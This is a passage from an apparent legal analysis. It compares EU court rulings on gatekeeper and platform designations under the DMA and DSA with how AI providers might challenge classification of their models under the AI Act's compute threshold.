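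ByteDance may lose its appeal. In October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, an adviser to the court, recommended dismissing it, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. Biondi agreed with the lower court that TikTok can be an important gateway even if its users also use other social networks. Judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, and observers expected a judgment within months.

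Meta lost a similar argument about its Messenger service. According to another press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Commission was allowed to count Messenger users who also used Facebook, and didn't have to open an investigation when Meta's arguments weren't strong enough.

Companies have had more success with the Commission itself. In September 2023 it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although they met the thresholds. In February 2024, after a five-month investigation, it decided not to designate Apple for iMessage or Microsoft for its Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service.

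Bing is the closest parallel to an AI model just above 10^25 FLOP. It had enough users to cross the threshold, but Microsoft could point out that it was tiny compared with Google Search. An AI provider could similarly show that its model is far behind the leaders. The comparison is weaker in two respects, because relative capability is harder to measure than relative use, and because Microsoft had no gatekeeper duties for Bing during the investigation, whereas an AI provider has to comply while it waits for a decision.

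### Disputing the count or the threshold

Two cases under the DSA concern user numbers. That law imposes extra duties on "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando, a fashion retailer, sells its own goods alongside those of other companies. It argued in case T-348/23 that only customers who saw other companies' goods should count, which would have put it below the threshold. The General Court dismissed the case in September 2025, holding that the Commission could count all 83 million customers because Zalando couldn't separate those customers from the rest.

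A similar problem could arise with compute. If a provider's chip logs mix exempt research with training that counts, the Commission might include everything and leave the provider to prove which part is exempt. This gives providers another reason to record the two separately. The DSA differs in that a platform's user numbers determine its status, while an AI provider that loses the argument about its compute can still dispute its model's capabilities.

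Amazon challenged the 45 million threshold itself in case T-367/23, arguing among other things that online shops don't pose systemic risks and that the rule violated its freedom to conduct a business. The court rejected the challenge in November 2025, finding that legislators had broad discretion to decide which platforms might be risky.

An AI provider would face the same difficulty if it argued that 10^25 FLOP is arbitrary. Showing that the threshold is out of date wouldn't help much either, since EU courts judge an act on the facts and law at the time of its adoption. The provider could argue instead that the Commission has neglected its duty to update the figure. But Article 51(3) requires an update only "when necessary", which gives the Commission considerable discretion, and a court wouldn't choose a new threshold itself.

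Two more promising cases concern the supervisory fee that the Commission charges very large platforms, based partly on their user numbers. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025) and a parallel Meta case, the General Court of the European Union annulled the fee decisions for 2023 because the Commission had set out its counting method in those decisions. The DSA required a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block. The court did not find that the Commission had miscounted, and it left the fees in place temporarily so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

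The Commission's rules for counting compute can determine whether a model is above the threshold, but they are in guidelines rather than a delegated act. In the earlier worked example, the company exceeded the threshold only because it had to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that it then discarded. The company could argue that a rule with that effect belongs in a delegated act, especially as Article 53(5) lets the Commission use one to set out methods for measuring compute.

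This argument is weaker than TikTok's. Article 53(5) concerns technical documentation, not classification, and the Commission can say that its guidelines merely interpret the word "cumulative". The provider's chances would improve if the Commission applied the guidelines as though they were binding.

### The Marketplace judgment

Meta won the part of its case about Marketplace. Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's “gatekeeper” designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes this as the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation.

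The Commission used a measure that Meta had once used internally to show that businesses used Marketplace. It counted people who posted at least 28 listings in a month, with at least 80% in one category, and found more than 100,000 in each year from 2020 to 2022. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the decision, Meta limited users to 20 listings per category each month, which left no business users by the Commission's measure.

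The Commission knew about the change but described it as a future one, and said that some users could still be businesses "depending on the factual circumstances". The General Court of the European Union found this reasoning vague and hypothetical. It also held that the Commission was wrong to rely only on data from the previous three years when deciding what kind of service Marketplace was.

The judgment could help providers whose models the Commission designates under Annex XIII. Suppose the Commission tests a model in April, the provider removes the model's most powerful tools in June, and the Commission designates it in July. The Commission would have to explain why the June version still qualifies. If it had chosen a benchmark score as its measure, it would also have to address the new version's score.

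A provider above 10^25 FLOP would benefit less. It can remove tools or lose customers, but it can't reduce the compute it has already used, so the presumption remains. Small errors by the Commission won't help the provider either, because the court annuls a decision only if the error could have affected the outcome.

According to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026), the Commission said Meta's victory would have little practical impact because Marketplace had been off its list since April 2025. But that removal applied only from then on, whereas annulment cancels a decision from the start. If a model's designation under Article 52(4) were annulled, there would be no basis for fining its provider for neglecting the extra duties before the annulment. A provider that gets a rejection of its arguments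 annulled gains less, because the presumption still applies until the Commission takes a new decision.
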